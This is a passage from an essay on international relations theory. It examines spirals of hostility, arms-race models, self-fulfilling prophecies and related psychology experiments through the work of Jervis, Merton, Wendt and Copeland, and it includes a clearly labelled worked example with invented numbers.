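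States also find it hard to see how they look to others. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy as a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies were to the British fleet.

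This blindness matters when a government tries to explain its rival's behaviour. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) distinguishes misreading a state's motives from misreading the situation it faces. When a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they were wrong about its motives. Jervis suggests that scholars should investigate whether mistakes about the situation are more common. As a result of this blindness, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states "underestimate their own role in causing others' hostility" and so think this hostility is harder to change than it is.

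In *Psychology and Security*, an essay on his own intellectual development, Jervis gives the example of North Korea. American officials believe it broke agreements made in 1994 and 2005. Jervis sees much truth in this, but thinks the officials do not appreciate how far the United States also failed to keep its commitments, especially under the 1994 agreement.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the consequences of this mistake. Nobody has estimated these figures for any real pair of states.

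A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that B is hostile and a 0.5 chance that B seeks only security. A hostile B expands its AI programme with probability 0.9, whatever A does. A security-seeking B expands with probability 0.6 if A races and 0.2 if A holds back.

| A's policy | A hostile B expands | A security-seeking B expands | Chance that B is hostile if it expands | Chance that B is hostile if it does not |
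|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hold back | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Out of 100 possible Bs, 50 are hostile and 50 seek security. If A races, 45 of the hostile states and 30 of the security-seekers expand, so 45 of the 75 expansions, or 60 per cent, come from hostile states. If A holds back, 45 hostile states still expand but only 10 security-seekers do, so hostile states account for 45 of the 55 expansions, or 82 per cent.

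An expansion is therefore weaker evidence of hostility when A has been racing, because A has given even a peaceful B a reason to expand. If A overlooks its own part and treats the expansion as unprovoked, it will be 82 per cent sure that B is hostile, when it should be 60 per cent sure. If B's type is fixed and B expands in five rounds running, a racing A should be about 88 per cent sure that B is hostile, but one that overlooks its own part will be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

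Holding back gives A better information, but if B turns out to be hostile, A will have fallen behind while finding out.

So far B's aims have stayed the same, as the conduct reading assumes. Now suppose that each round of hostile treatment turns a security-seeking B hostile with probability 0.1. Of the original 50 security-seekers, 45 are left after one round and about 30 after five. The true chance that B is hostile has risen from 0.50 to about 0.70, before A takes account of anything B has done. A's policy has changed the probability A was trying to estimate, so even if A had allowed correctly for its own part in every expansion, it would have been estimating what B was like at the start.

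The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of hostility would rise only to about 0.55, and at zero the example returns to the conduct reading. The example also assumes that hostile states never soften. Only evidence about real states could show what the rates are, or whether they differ from zero.

The example cannot represent hostility as a constructed role because it treats hostility as a property of B alone, which B would keep if A disappeared.

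### How far fear alone can go

Jervis thought spirals happen partly because the people caught in them do not understand them. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that even fully rational players who understood everything could end up in an arms race that almost none of them wanted.

In their model, two players decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each player's type is its private cost of building, which includes moral reluctance and other uses for the money. A player that stays unarmed while the other builds suffers a loss, *d*, larger than any player's cost of building. A player that builds alone makes a small gain. A few players have costs below that gain, so they will build whatever the other does. All the others would prefer that neither side built.

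The result depends on how costs vary among the possible types. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of types whose cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible cost, the game has only one equilibrium, in which every type builds. This holds no matter how rare the aggressive types are.

Another set of invented numbers shows why. Suppose types' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the loss from being caught unarmed is 120 and the gain from building alone is 1. Then 1 per cent of types will build in any case. Because of that small risk of losing 120, types with costs up to about 2.2 will also build. Now 2.2 per cent of types will build, so those with costs up to 3.6 will too, and so on. After seventeen steps, every type builds. These steps take place entirely in the players' reasoning, before anyone has built anything.

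The chain stops if types with low costs are rare enough, and it cannot start if everyone knows what one of the players wants. Talk can also break it, even though every player would like the other to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, fairly tough players say that they are hawks, while the most aggressive and the most peaceful both say that they are doves. If both players say that they are hawks, each recognises that the other is not among the most aggressive, and neither builds. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both build. If both say that they are doves, the peaceful ones do not build, because the fairly tough players have left the group and too few likely builders remain to restart the chain. When aggressive types are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing.

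Peaceful players will sometimes suffer for trusting others. Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler as an insincere dove, who in 1935 signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to honour it.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the same players with the same aims can be certain to race if they cannot talk and almost certain to stay at peace if they can. The start or end of a race between two states is therefore not, by itself, evidence that either state's interests have changed. The model is not evidence that interests stay fixed either, because Baliga and Sjöström assumed that they do.

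Other formal work includes more of what constructivists care about. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) study rivals who learn about each other gradually, cannot observe each other's actions perfectly and may be wrong about what the other believes. Their repeated game can produce spirals, traps and cycles of conflict. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes a player who is not hostile but fears that the opponent thinks he is. Wendt agrees that game theorists can handle cases in which each side considers how it looks to the other.

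### Whether a richer type can absorb the rest

A rationalist can answer the interest reading by building the change into the model. One way is to let a type change between rounds, with a probability that depends on the rival's behavior, as in the worked example. Another is to define a type as a whole pattern of response. B's type might be to stay peaceful if A holds back but turn hostile after five rounds of threats. That type never changes, and A's policy only determines which part of the pattern A sees.

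Wendt concedes much of this. He writes that a theory that starts from independent individuals can include an account of how society forms their interests, as long as the account is causal. He had already noted in 1992 that some rationalists were studying how preferences form, though he thought this took them beyond rationalism as he understood it. Constructivists would therefore be wrong to say that game theorists cannot represent the interest reading mathematically.

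But a flexible enough pattern of response can fit any history once the history is known. If B turned hostile, the modeller can say it was the type that would. To predict anything, the modeller must say in advance which patterns are likely, and that takes a theory of how treatment affects aims, which is what constructivists were asking for. A also needs to know what B would become under each policy, so it can no longer just find out whether B is hostile and then choose a policy.

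A rationalist might instead argue that states want only to survive, and that everything else, including hostility, is strategy. The interest reading would then reduce to the conduct reading. Wendt himself counts survival among the needs that all states have. But if hostility is only a strategy, "hostile" and "security-seeking" are no longer types, and the signals in a reassurance model have no fixed type to reveal. Both sides therefore need aims more specific than survival and more lasting than a single policy. The factual question is whether hostile treatment changes such aims.

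The two readings predict different things if A stops racing after five rounds. With the numbers used earlier, the conduct reading implies that B's overall chance of expanding falls from 0.75 to 0.55. On the interest reading, it falls only from about 0.81 to 0.69, because some security-seekers have become hostile and stay hostile. Researchers might detect this difference across many cases but could hardly detect it in one. A frightened B may also take years to believe that A has stopped, and until then it will look like a B whose aims have changed. Records of what B's officials wanted, and when they began to want it, would be better evidence than B's behaviour.

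Even if a state's aims are shown to have changed, the cause might not be how other states treated it. In his essay, Jervis observes that a country might seek nuclear weapons only for security and find that its ambitions grow once it has them. Its interests would then have changed because of its new capabilities. In his 1978 article, he also warns that new leaders may come to power and values may shift. Dale Copeland later used this worry about future intentions to argue against Wendt. Jervis claims only that a spiral can run without any change in aims, not that aims are permanent.

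The role reading is harder for a rationalist to absorb, because it is not about change. A rationalist would restate it in terms of beliefs, saying that two states are enemies if each thinks the other is hostile, each thinks that the other thinks so, and so on. Wendt replies that the meaning of a belief depends partly on things outside the believer's head, and uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. In an imagined community that also uses the word for pains in the thigh, the same man with the same thoughts would be right. Wendt argues that, similarly, whether sending troops abroad counts as intervention or aggression depends on what states in general accept, regardless of what the government that sent them believes.

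He also admits that the argument has limits. The man went to the doctor because of his pain and what he believed caused it, not because of how his neighbours used the word. An analyst can likewise forecast B's next move from what B's officials want and believe, including what they believe about A, and the role reading adds little to that forecast.

The constructivist account adds more when the question is whether A's description of the relationship is true. Suppose A believes it is in a race with B, while B is pursuing its own plans and largely ignoring A. A is mistaken, and a signalling model can describe the mistake. But if A acts on its belief, and B notices and begins to compete, the two are in a race and A's belief is correct. The evidence would then seem to show that A had been right from the start. This is the danger in what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

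## Self-fulfilling prophecies of hostility and the experiments that test them

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined the term as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". He gave the example of an imaginary bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is sound until a rumour that it is insolvent sends customers to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its customers at once, so each withdrawal makes the others' savings less safe and gives them more reason to join the queue. The bank soon fails, and people who believed the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

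Merton thought nations could do something similar. If two governments are convinced that war between them is inevitable, each will answer the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their growing stockpiles will help to bring the war about. He gave this example only a few lines and named no countries. Most of the article is about race relations in the United States, where he had better evidence. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of most jobs by the unions, many Black workers took work at firms whose employees were on strike. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers. These workers may well have simply wanted a job throughout.

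Bank runs are a less reliable example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed research on American bank runs and found scant evidence that they often ruined solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed differed in important ways from the survivors before the panic began. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the people in the queue, and sound banks could survive by keeping the large depositors' confidence. A belief that comes true may have been right from the start rather than self-fulfilling, and this is probably more common.

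### Four conditions for a prophecy of hostility

Suppose government A believes B is hostile, and B is later hostile. Merton's definition implies three conditions for calling this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and asking what would have happened without A's belief adds a fourth.

1. A's belief was false, or at least unfounded, when A formed it.
2. The belief changed how A treated B.
3. That treatment changed B.
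4. B would not have changed in this way otherwise.

The word "unfounded" allows for cases in which B had no settled attitude at the start. Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand, but if it would have dispersed quietly had the police held back, their belief that it was hostile helped to produce the violence. Biggs calls such beliefs "false or arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have produced a different result. This fits the constructivist account, in which two states may have no fixed intentions towards each other when they first meet.

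Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what has happened. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, A overlooks its own part, as the states in Jervis's spirals do, and thinks its belief merely reflected what B was like. British drivers, who keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, don't meet this requirement because they know this is the reason and switch sides when they reach France.

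The table compares a prophecy of this kind with four cases that can look like it or that people may confuse with it.

| Case | A's belief at the start | Effect of A's treatment on B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Unfounded | Makes B hostile |
| Correct forecast | True | B was hostile anyway |
| Spiral between hostile states | True, and B is right about A too | Intensifies an existing hostility |
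| Coincidence | Unfounded | None, because B turns hostile for reasons of its own, such as a coup |
| Self-negating prophecy | A plausible warning | Prevents the hostility that A expected |

Merton mentioned self-negating prophecies in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". For example, fear of a war may lead a government to open talks that prevent it. Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, argues that theories of world politics can be self-fulfilling or self-negating. He regards the democratic peace, the theory that democracies do not fight each other, as self-fulfilling. He describes the "clash of civilizations", which predicts conflict between the world's major cultures, as self-negating at present but capable of becoming self-fulfilling. So a frightening prediction does not always make the feared event more likely,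 and researchers have to find out how people responded to it.

Whether A's belief comes true also depends on exactly what A believes. On the conduct reading, a prediction that B will arm can come true while a belief that B wants to harm A stays false, however many weapons B has bought. That belief comes true only on the interest reading, and a belief that B is an enemy can come true on the role reading.

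Governments may have sensible reasons for acting on weak evidence. Biggs points out that police may think attacking a crowd that would have gone home is a much less serious mistake than holding back from one that turns violent. Realists make a similar argument about states. But this argument covers only the harm from misjudging what B already is, and leaves out the chance that A's precautions will change B.

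### Is realism a self-fulfilling prophecy?

In 1992 Wendt used Merton's idea to criticize realist theory. He argued that realists treat competition between states as separate from the practices that produce it. In his view, competitive policies then help create the insecurity they are meant to address, and realism becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Wendt would need evidence that officials acted on their belief in power politics and would have acted differently without it. Showing that officials hold the belief and that states practise power politics would not be enough, because realists would expect both and would say that officials hold the belief because experience supports it. Biggs raises the same difficulty about another of Merton's examples, the claim that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they thought Black pupils less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief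 mainly served to justify hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better-funded schools. A foreign minister may likewise quote realist doctrine to justify a policy chosen for other reasons.

Finance offers a clearer example of a theory changing what it describes. As Biggs recounts, economists devised a formula for the price of stock options before a formal market in them existed. Traders then used the formula, with data sheets that one of its inventors sold them, and prices came to match its predictions closely. Prices stopped matching with the crash of 1987, when traders learned that the formula underestimated how sharply share prices could move. Researchers could date the theory, show that traders relied on it and compare its predictions with prices. Doing the same for realism would be very hard, because states competed for power long before scholars developed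 theories to explain why. Houghton remarks that constructivists often say that theories shape the world but have seldom studied the empirical consequences.

Wendt's argument about predators also creates a problem for his charge of self-fulfilling prophecy, because a predator's neighbours are right to expect an attack. He suggests that the predator's aggression probably comes at least partly from earlier interaction, perhaps because others victimised it, and he mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as possible examples. The prophecy would then have begun with the treatment that produced the predator. But Wendt would have to show this for each predator, and domestic politics might explain the aggression just as well.

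Psychologists can repeat an encounter many times and change only what people believe about each other, which historians cannot do with the events of the 1920s. Psychology experiments are therefore the most direct tests available of whether expecting hostility can produce it.

### Competitors who find competitors everywhere

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a version from Santa Barbara's (1972) doctoral thesis, each player gains 5 points if both cooperate and loses 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 10 and the other loses 10. Suppose a player who hopes for mutual cooperation meets one determined to come out ahead. The cooperative player loses 10 points in the first round. Defecting would cut that loss to 5, so the cooperative player soon defects too, and the competitive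 player now sees an opponent who defects.

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, argued that competitive people repeatedly draw competition even from cooperative partners and conclude that everyone is competitive. Cooperative people see more of the variety among their partners, so they believe that some people are cooperative and others are not. Kelley and Stahelski inferred this pattern from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, then compared it with other evidence. According to Santa Barbara, that evidence included bargaining experiments from many countries and surveys about confrontations between students and university administrators.

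In long games, behaviour reveals even less about what each player originally wanted. Santa Barbara describes experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in which pairs played 300 rounds. About half of the players cooperated in the first round, but most pairs eventually settled into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The correlation between partners' choices was typically above 0.9. Someone who watched only the later rounds could not have told which of two defectors had set out to cooperate.

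The results fit the conduct reading, since the cooperative player can change tactics and still prefer mutual cooperation. They are weaker evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense, because in Kelley and Stahelski's explanation the competitive behaviour starts with disposition rather than belief. On this account, competitive people form a low opinion of others from the responses they get, and that opinion may then help sustain the behaviour.

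Later tests have given mixed results. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, classified 158 people as cooperators or noncooperators and paired them in games with either a cooperative or a competitive payoff structure. The noncooperators expected others to be competitive and misidentified cooperative opponents, largely as Kelley and Stahelski had predicted. But in mixed pairs the two players' behaviour grew more alike, so cooperators also influenced noncooperators.

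Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much larger sample of 784 students. They asked competitive people to play a cooperator and looked at whether this also changed their view of others. They concluded that people's views of others depended on the role they had chosen for the moment, not on their personality type. This gives some support to the constructivist idea that roles matter, although a role that one student agrees to play is much less than a relationship that two parties share.

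The pattern may also be weaker when people have somebody particular in mind. *Perceived consensus of one's social value orientation in different populations* (Iedema and Poppe, 1995) found it in people's expectations of others in general but not of a specific group. A government judging one rival seems closer to the second case. *Beliefs about the social orientations of others* (Aksoy and Weesie, 2012) confirmed that people tend to expect others to resemble themselves. But in its data, individualists, who care only about their own results, expected the least variety in others. Kelley and Stahelski's account would not predict that they would expect less variety than competitors.

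### The noise experiment

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, came closer to a true test of the prophecy, because they supplied the belief themselves. They recruited 108 male students at the University of Minnesota and divided them into groups of three strangers. Two in each group competed from separate rooms in a test of reaction time. These two took turns controlling a "noise weapon", which could slow the opponent down with a sound at one of six levels, from inoffensive to very irritating.

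Before the contest, one player read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in but that Snyder and Swann had written. In half of the groups, it described a man who loved contact sports and thought of himself as cruel, aggressive and competitive. In the other half, it described a man who enjoyed poetry and sailing and thought of himself as kind and cooperative. The real opponent knew nothing about the questionnaire. Chance decided which description a player read, so the belief that the opponent was hostile was unfounded, and the groups given the kind description served as a comparison.

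Players treated their opponent more harshly when they expected him to be hostile. Among players with that expectation, 61.1 per cent chose noise levels that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 27.7 per cent of those who expected a gentle opponent. With 36 groups split equally, that is 11 of 18 players compared with 5 of 18. One player explained that a man who calls himself a bit cruel obviously means to play tough. The opponents wrongly expected to be hostile then behaved with more hostility than the others did, fulfilling the expectation.

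Snyder and Swann then paired each of these opponents with a new partner, who had read no questionnaire, and let the opponent use the noise weapon first. They had told half of the opponents that people's choice of noise level depends on their character, and the other half that it depends on how the other player treats them. The extra hostility continued with the new partner only among those who had been given the character explanation.

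The first contest supports the conduct reading, since answering loud noise with loud noise requires no new aim. The second comes closer to the interest and role readings, because some men were now hostile to a person who had done nothing to them. It also suggests a refinement of Wendt's mirror theory, because whether hostile treatment had a lasting effect depended on how the men explained their own behaviour. Similarly, a government that says it is arming because its neighbour has armed can stop when the neighbour does, but it would find stopping harder if it had come to describe its arsenal as part of the nation's character.

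This is a lot to conclude from a small experiment. The comparison that showed the lasting effect had about nine men in each of four conditions. Snyder and Swann also supplied the men's explanations of their own behaviour but did not check whether the men accepted them, partly for fear that further questions would reveal the procedure.

Experiments with teachers test the underlying effect more broadly. Researchers tell the teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, are unusually promising. Biggs cites a combined analysis that found, under the most favourable conditions, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in those pupils' test scores, which put about 63 per cent of them above the middle of the comparison group. Similar experiments with trainees in the Israeli army found a larger effect of 0.86 standard deviations. These experiments show that expectations can change behaviour, but they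 tested only high expectations. Biggs finds it less clear why people should conform to a poor opinion of them rather than try to disprove it. He does cite an experiment in which people who believed that others mistrusted them were less likely to behave in a trustworthy way.

Unlike Snyder and Swann's players, some people give way when they expect a tough opponent. In *From Self-Prediction to Self-Defeat* (2003), Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky found that negotiators predicted they would become tougher if they faced a very competitive opponent. In actual negotiations, those who expected such an opponent became less competitive and set themselves less ambitious limits. A state that expects hostility might also give way, particularly if it is weak, and the prophecy of mutual hostility would then fail because the second condition was not met.

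### One game, two names

In the noise experiment, the false belief was about a person. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, changed only the game's name. Their first experiment used 48 male Stanford students, whose dormitory advisers had predicted whether they would cooperate. The students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers called the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the rest. In the first round, about a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. The advisers' predictions did not help distinguish the students who cooperated from those who did not.

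A second experiment, with Israeli fighter pilots as players and their instructors as predictors, also found that the game's name mattered and the players' reputations did not. In both experiments, the predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the name. They attributed to the players' character what came largely from the situation, which is roughly the mistake Jervis described among political leaders.

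A game's name might change what players want or what they expect from each other. Pletzer et al. (2018) describe a long-standing hypothesis that cooperation requires both a wish to cooperate and an expectation that the other side will. In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested the two explanations using a game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The community name again produced more cooperation when both players chose at once, but the difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. The name seems to have worked through expectations, because a change in what players wanted should still have affected those who knew what their partner had done.

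This replication confirms the effect but favours the narrower conduct reading of it, and it fits the rationalist view that roles are really beliefs about what others believe. A constructivist could reply that a role consists of exactly these shared expectations, and that both players got them together from the name. In international politics, no experimenter gives both sides the same name for their interaction. One government may call the relationship a contest while the other rejects that description, and the effect could then be quite different.

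### How people judge other countries

*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (2007), by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, reports experiments in the United States and Spain that varied the military balance between two countries and how far they shared an identity. Participants felt more threatened when the other country was stronger, as realists would expect. But a sense of shared identity made them feel less threatened, which supports Wendt's comparison of Canada and Cuba.

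These experiments help explain why people come to believe that another country is hostile, which is the first step in a self-fulfilling prophecy. They do not test how that belief affects the other country, because no participant was the target of the belief. They therefore do not rule out any of the three readings.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*. They found that both publics reasoned in ways consistent with the security dilemma. They also tested a common remedy, asking people to look at a situation from the other side's point of view. This helped less than scholars had hoped, and could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's identity or goals.

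*From Glue to Gasoline* found a similar problem in experiments outside politics. Taking another person's perspective encouraged helpful impulses in cooperative settings. In competitive settings it made people more competitive, and more willing to behave unethically to protect themselves from what they imagined the other person might do. If this holds for officials, telling them to think like a state they already regard as a rival could make matters worse. Both sets of results concern fear and expected behaviour, so they fit the conduct reading best, and neither shows that people's underlying aims changed.

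### From strangers to states

Random assignment in the laboratory experiments guarantees that the belief was unfounded and shows what would have happened without it, which no historical case can do. But it cannot show how often people form unfounded beliefs on their own. Biggs notes that teachers' expectations are usually accurate, in the sense that they match pupils' earlier results. Governments have intelligence services and long records of each other's conduct, so many of their suspicions may be accurate too, though their rivals try to deceive them more systematically than pupils usually deceive teachers.

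The experiments are also much shorter than relationships between states. Wendt expects the effects of interaction to build up over many rounds, but Biggs reports that the effects of teachers' expectations seem to diminish over the years. This may be partly because pupils move on to new teachers, whereas two great powers cannot easily get away from each other. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that repetition always deepens the effect.

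Biggs distinguishes several ways in which treatment can change the person who receives it, and some apply to states better than others. Sometimes the treatment changes the other side's incentives. A crowd under attack has reason to fight back, even if nobody in it accepts that they were a violent mob. This mechanism does not depend on any particular psychology, so it applies with little difficulty to a government that faces a hostile neighbour.

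In other cases the prophecy comes true only if the person accepts the belief, as a pupil may accept a teacher's low opinion and stop studying. Snyder and Swann likewise found that hostility lasted only in men who had learned to see their behaviour as part of their character. For something comparable to happen in a state, many officials and citizens would have to accept the belief, and it would have to survive changes of government. Experiments on individuals therefore support the conduct reading for states more strongly than the interest or role readings, which need evidence from the states themselves.

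## The objection that states can never be sure of a rival's future intentions

A government cannot know whether its suspicions of a rival are unfounded, and even an accurate judgement of the rival's intentions may be out of date in ten years. Realists argue that because a state cannot know what a rival will want, it has to prepare for what the rival could do.

### Copeland's argument

Dale Copeland developed this objection in "The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism" (2000), a review of Wendt's 1999 book. He starts with the difficulty of knowing a rival's present intentions. Wendt had argued that Waltz could explain conflict only with an unstated assumption about what states want, since states content with what they have would form a fairly stable system and states bent on conquest would not. Copeland replies that uncertainty about each other's intentions can be enough to make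 two security-seeking states fight.

Deception makes a rival's intentions even harder to know. A state planning an attack gains by appearing peaceful, as Hitler did when he signed the naval accord of 1935. Copeland criticizes Wendt for not addressing this incentive. In the story of Ego and Alter, Wendt notes that Ego partly manages how its gesture looks, but he doesn't consider what happens if Ego has a reason to mislead.

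Copeland uses this objection to criticise Wendt's three cultures of anarchy, which Wendt distinguishes largely by how cooperatively states behave. A cooperative state may be peaceful or hiding its aims. Its real reasons for following a norm are private, so the shared ideas that Wendt emphasises cannot reveal them.

The next premise is that states can never be sure of a rival's future intentions. Even if a government is fairly sure that its neighbour wants only security, the neighbour may change for domestic reasons, such as a revolution or an election. Better intelligence could in principle reduce uncertainty about present intentions, but it cannot reveal plans that nobody has made yet. Costly signals have the same limitation. The West may have learned a good deal about Gorbachev's government from his concessions, but they could not guarantee how a successor would behave. Copeland's objection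 is therefore also a problem for reassurance theorists, who usually treat a state's type as fixed.

Copeland concludes that a prudent state must watch relative power even when its relationships are good. It should worry especially about decline, because a friendly neighbour that has become much stronger may later turn aggressive, when it is too late for the weaker state to catch up.

He finds it ironic that constructivists criticise realists for treating states' identities as fixed, because the more changeable identities are, the less a state can rely on today's friend remaining one. If identities were fixed, a government that had once identified a friend could stop worrying. The problem is particularly awkward for Wendt, whose theory sets aside domestic politics, which other constructivists see as a major source of change. If diplomacy has little effect on a neighbour's political system,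 treating the neighbour well will not ensure that it stays friendly.

Changeable identities do give states a reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on what causes the change. If a neighbour turns hostile for purely domestic reasons, another state's precautions cannot have caused it, and their main cost is money. If the neighbour turns hostile partly because of how others treat it, the precautions may help to produce the danger. An enemy can also stop being one, so changeable identities are a reason to keep reviewing hostile relationships as well as friendly ones.

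In *To the Pacific?*, a review of the collection, Keeley sees a second irony, this one in Copeland's argument. By stressing uncertainty about intentions, Copeland reopens the question of how states form them, and he looks to domestic politics for part of the answer. Keeley concludes that anarchy still cannot explain as much as realists claim. He also notes that Wendt's response to his critics in the collection does fairly little to defend the 1999 book. Wendt's more useful answers are in the book itself and in an earlier exchange with Mearsheimer.

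### Accepting the assumptions and rejecting the conclusion

Mearsheimer's 1994 article attacked constructivists and several other schools together as "critical theory". According to Wendt, Mearsheimer presented the dispute as one between a theory of war and a theory of peace, and repeatedly mentioned the critical theorists' hopes for a better world. Mearsheimer also asked why states come to share one set of ideas about international politics rather than another. Wendt thought this was the right question but rejected Mearsheimer's description of the dispute. A theory of how states come to see each other as enemies has to explain wars as well as peace.

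Replying in *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) accepted all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denied that they settle whether states will compete. He repeated his 1992 point that states should act on probabilities, remarking that he could not be certain of walking safely to class even in his own country. To estimate those probabilities, a state needs to know something about its relationship with the other state. The United States worries more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than 500 British ones, and the five assumptions don't explain why. Mearsheimer had allowed that some states are especially friendly for historical or ideological reasons, but Wendt replied that this doesn't explain how they became friends in a world that supposedly gives them constant reason for fear.

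This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty alone forces states to assume the worst. The comparison with walking to class is weaker, because a pedestrian can call the police. In the 1999 book, Wendt admits that the problem is more serious for states, which have fewer institutions to rely on and may not survive a mistake. He accepts that assuming the worst could be rational if states knew nothing about each other and a single error would destroy them.

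But he thinks modern states are hardly ever in that position. Many have dealt with each other for decades or centuries. They know something about each other's grievances and ways of settling disputes, and they have acted on guesses about each other and corrected the wrong ones. He asks whether it would be rational for France to ignore all this and assume the worst about Germany.

Wendt adds that states know something about the conditions under which others might change. This is the closest he comes to answering Copeland, and it is brief. Past experience makes the future less uncertain, but not safe. Germany signed a pact renouncing war in 1928, but after a change of regime that few French officials could have predicted then, it invaded France in 1940.

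The two men also disagreed about Gorbachev. Wendt agreed with Mearsheimer that nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but argued that another leader might have responded to Soviet decline more aggressively. The example supports Wendt's claim that anarchy did not dictate Soviet policy. It also supports Copeland, because if policy depended so heavily on the leader, other governments had good reason to worry about the next one.

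### One predator among peaceful states

Realists can explain power politics without supposing that most states are aggressive. One aggressive state, or predator, is enough, because its neighbours must arm themselves or risk destruction. Wendt wrote in 1992 that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists". He called the argument compelling, partly because it assumes so little.

He still denied that the possibility of a predator forces states to compete, since one may be very unlikely to appear. Once one appears, the effect depends on how many other states there are and how they already regard each other. With only two states, the victim must look after itself. With more, much depends on when the predator appears. If it appears just after first contact, its victims will have to defend themselves separately at first, though they may later combine against it. If the states already distrust each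 other deeply, they will struggle to form an alliance and will probably fall out once the danger has passed.

If the other states already see an attack on one as an attack on all, they will defend the victim even when the predator does not threaten them. A predator weaker than the group will lose, and the group's habits of cooperation will survive. But if the predator is strong enough to resist the whole group, the two-state case applies again, with the group as one party and the predator as the other.

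In 1995 Wendt added that predators prosper where peaceful states are "divided or naive". The word "naive" implies that trust among the peaceful states is not enough, which is a partial concession to the realists. These states must also be ready to recognise a predator and act against it. Copeland's argument implies that any of them could in time become the predator, so they cannot entirely stop watching each other.

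For Wendt, whether other states can change a predator depends on why it is aggressive. He compares aggression that comes wholly from human nature or domestic politics to a genetic trait. Other states learn to respond in kind, and they continue until someone defeats the predator or it changes from within. If the predator learned aggression from earlier treatment, he thinks that concessions, reassurance or other outside influences might change it. He considers this case more likely, but offers little evidence for it.

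Even if Wendt is right, the distinction may come too late to help the predator's neighbours. They have to choose a policy before historians can establish where the aggression came from, and if outside treatment can't change the predator, concessions may only make it stronger. Past mistreatment might also have produced aims that good treatment can no longer reverse. Wendt's answer shows that a predator need not turn a whole system hostile, but it doesn't show that the states nearest to it can safely wait to see how it behaves.

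### Whether groups favour themselves from the start

Wendt's story of first contact assumed that Ego and Alter had no prior attitude towards each other. In "Anarchy and Identity" (1995), Jonathan Mercer objected that groups are never so neutral. He relied on social identity theory, experimental work in social psychology which finds that people who sort themselves and others into groups routinely favour their own. As Wendt summarises the argument, Mercer concluded that states are self-interested by nature, so anarchy leads to a world in which each looks after itself.

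Wendt accepted much of this in 1999. A state exists only as long as its members distinguish themselves from outsiders, and its government depends on citizens who want their own interests to come first. He wrote that, other things being equal, the international system is biased towards the kind of thinking realists describe. When states first form a system, no institutions restrain them, so those that happen to be aggressive tend to do well at the others' expense.

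Wendt thinks this may help explain why the number of independent political units in the world fell from about 600,000 in 1000 BC, by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate, to about 200 today. Units that were bad at power politics presumably disappeared more often. Imitation may have spread aggression even faster, as states that saw trusting neighbours conquered copied the conquerors.

Wendt and Mercer still disagree about whether this bias settles the question. The experiments show that people favour their own group, not that they attack others. People can also come to include former outsiders in their group, and Mercer acknowledged that some members of the European Union had formed a shared identity. Wendt adds that the pressure to compete has weakened because modern states rarely die.

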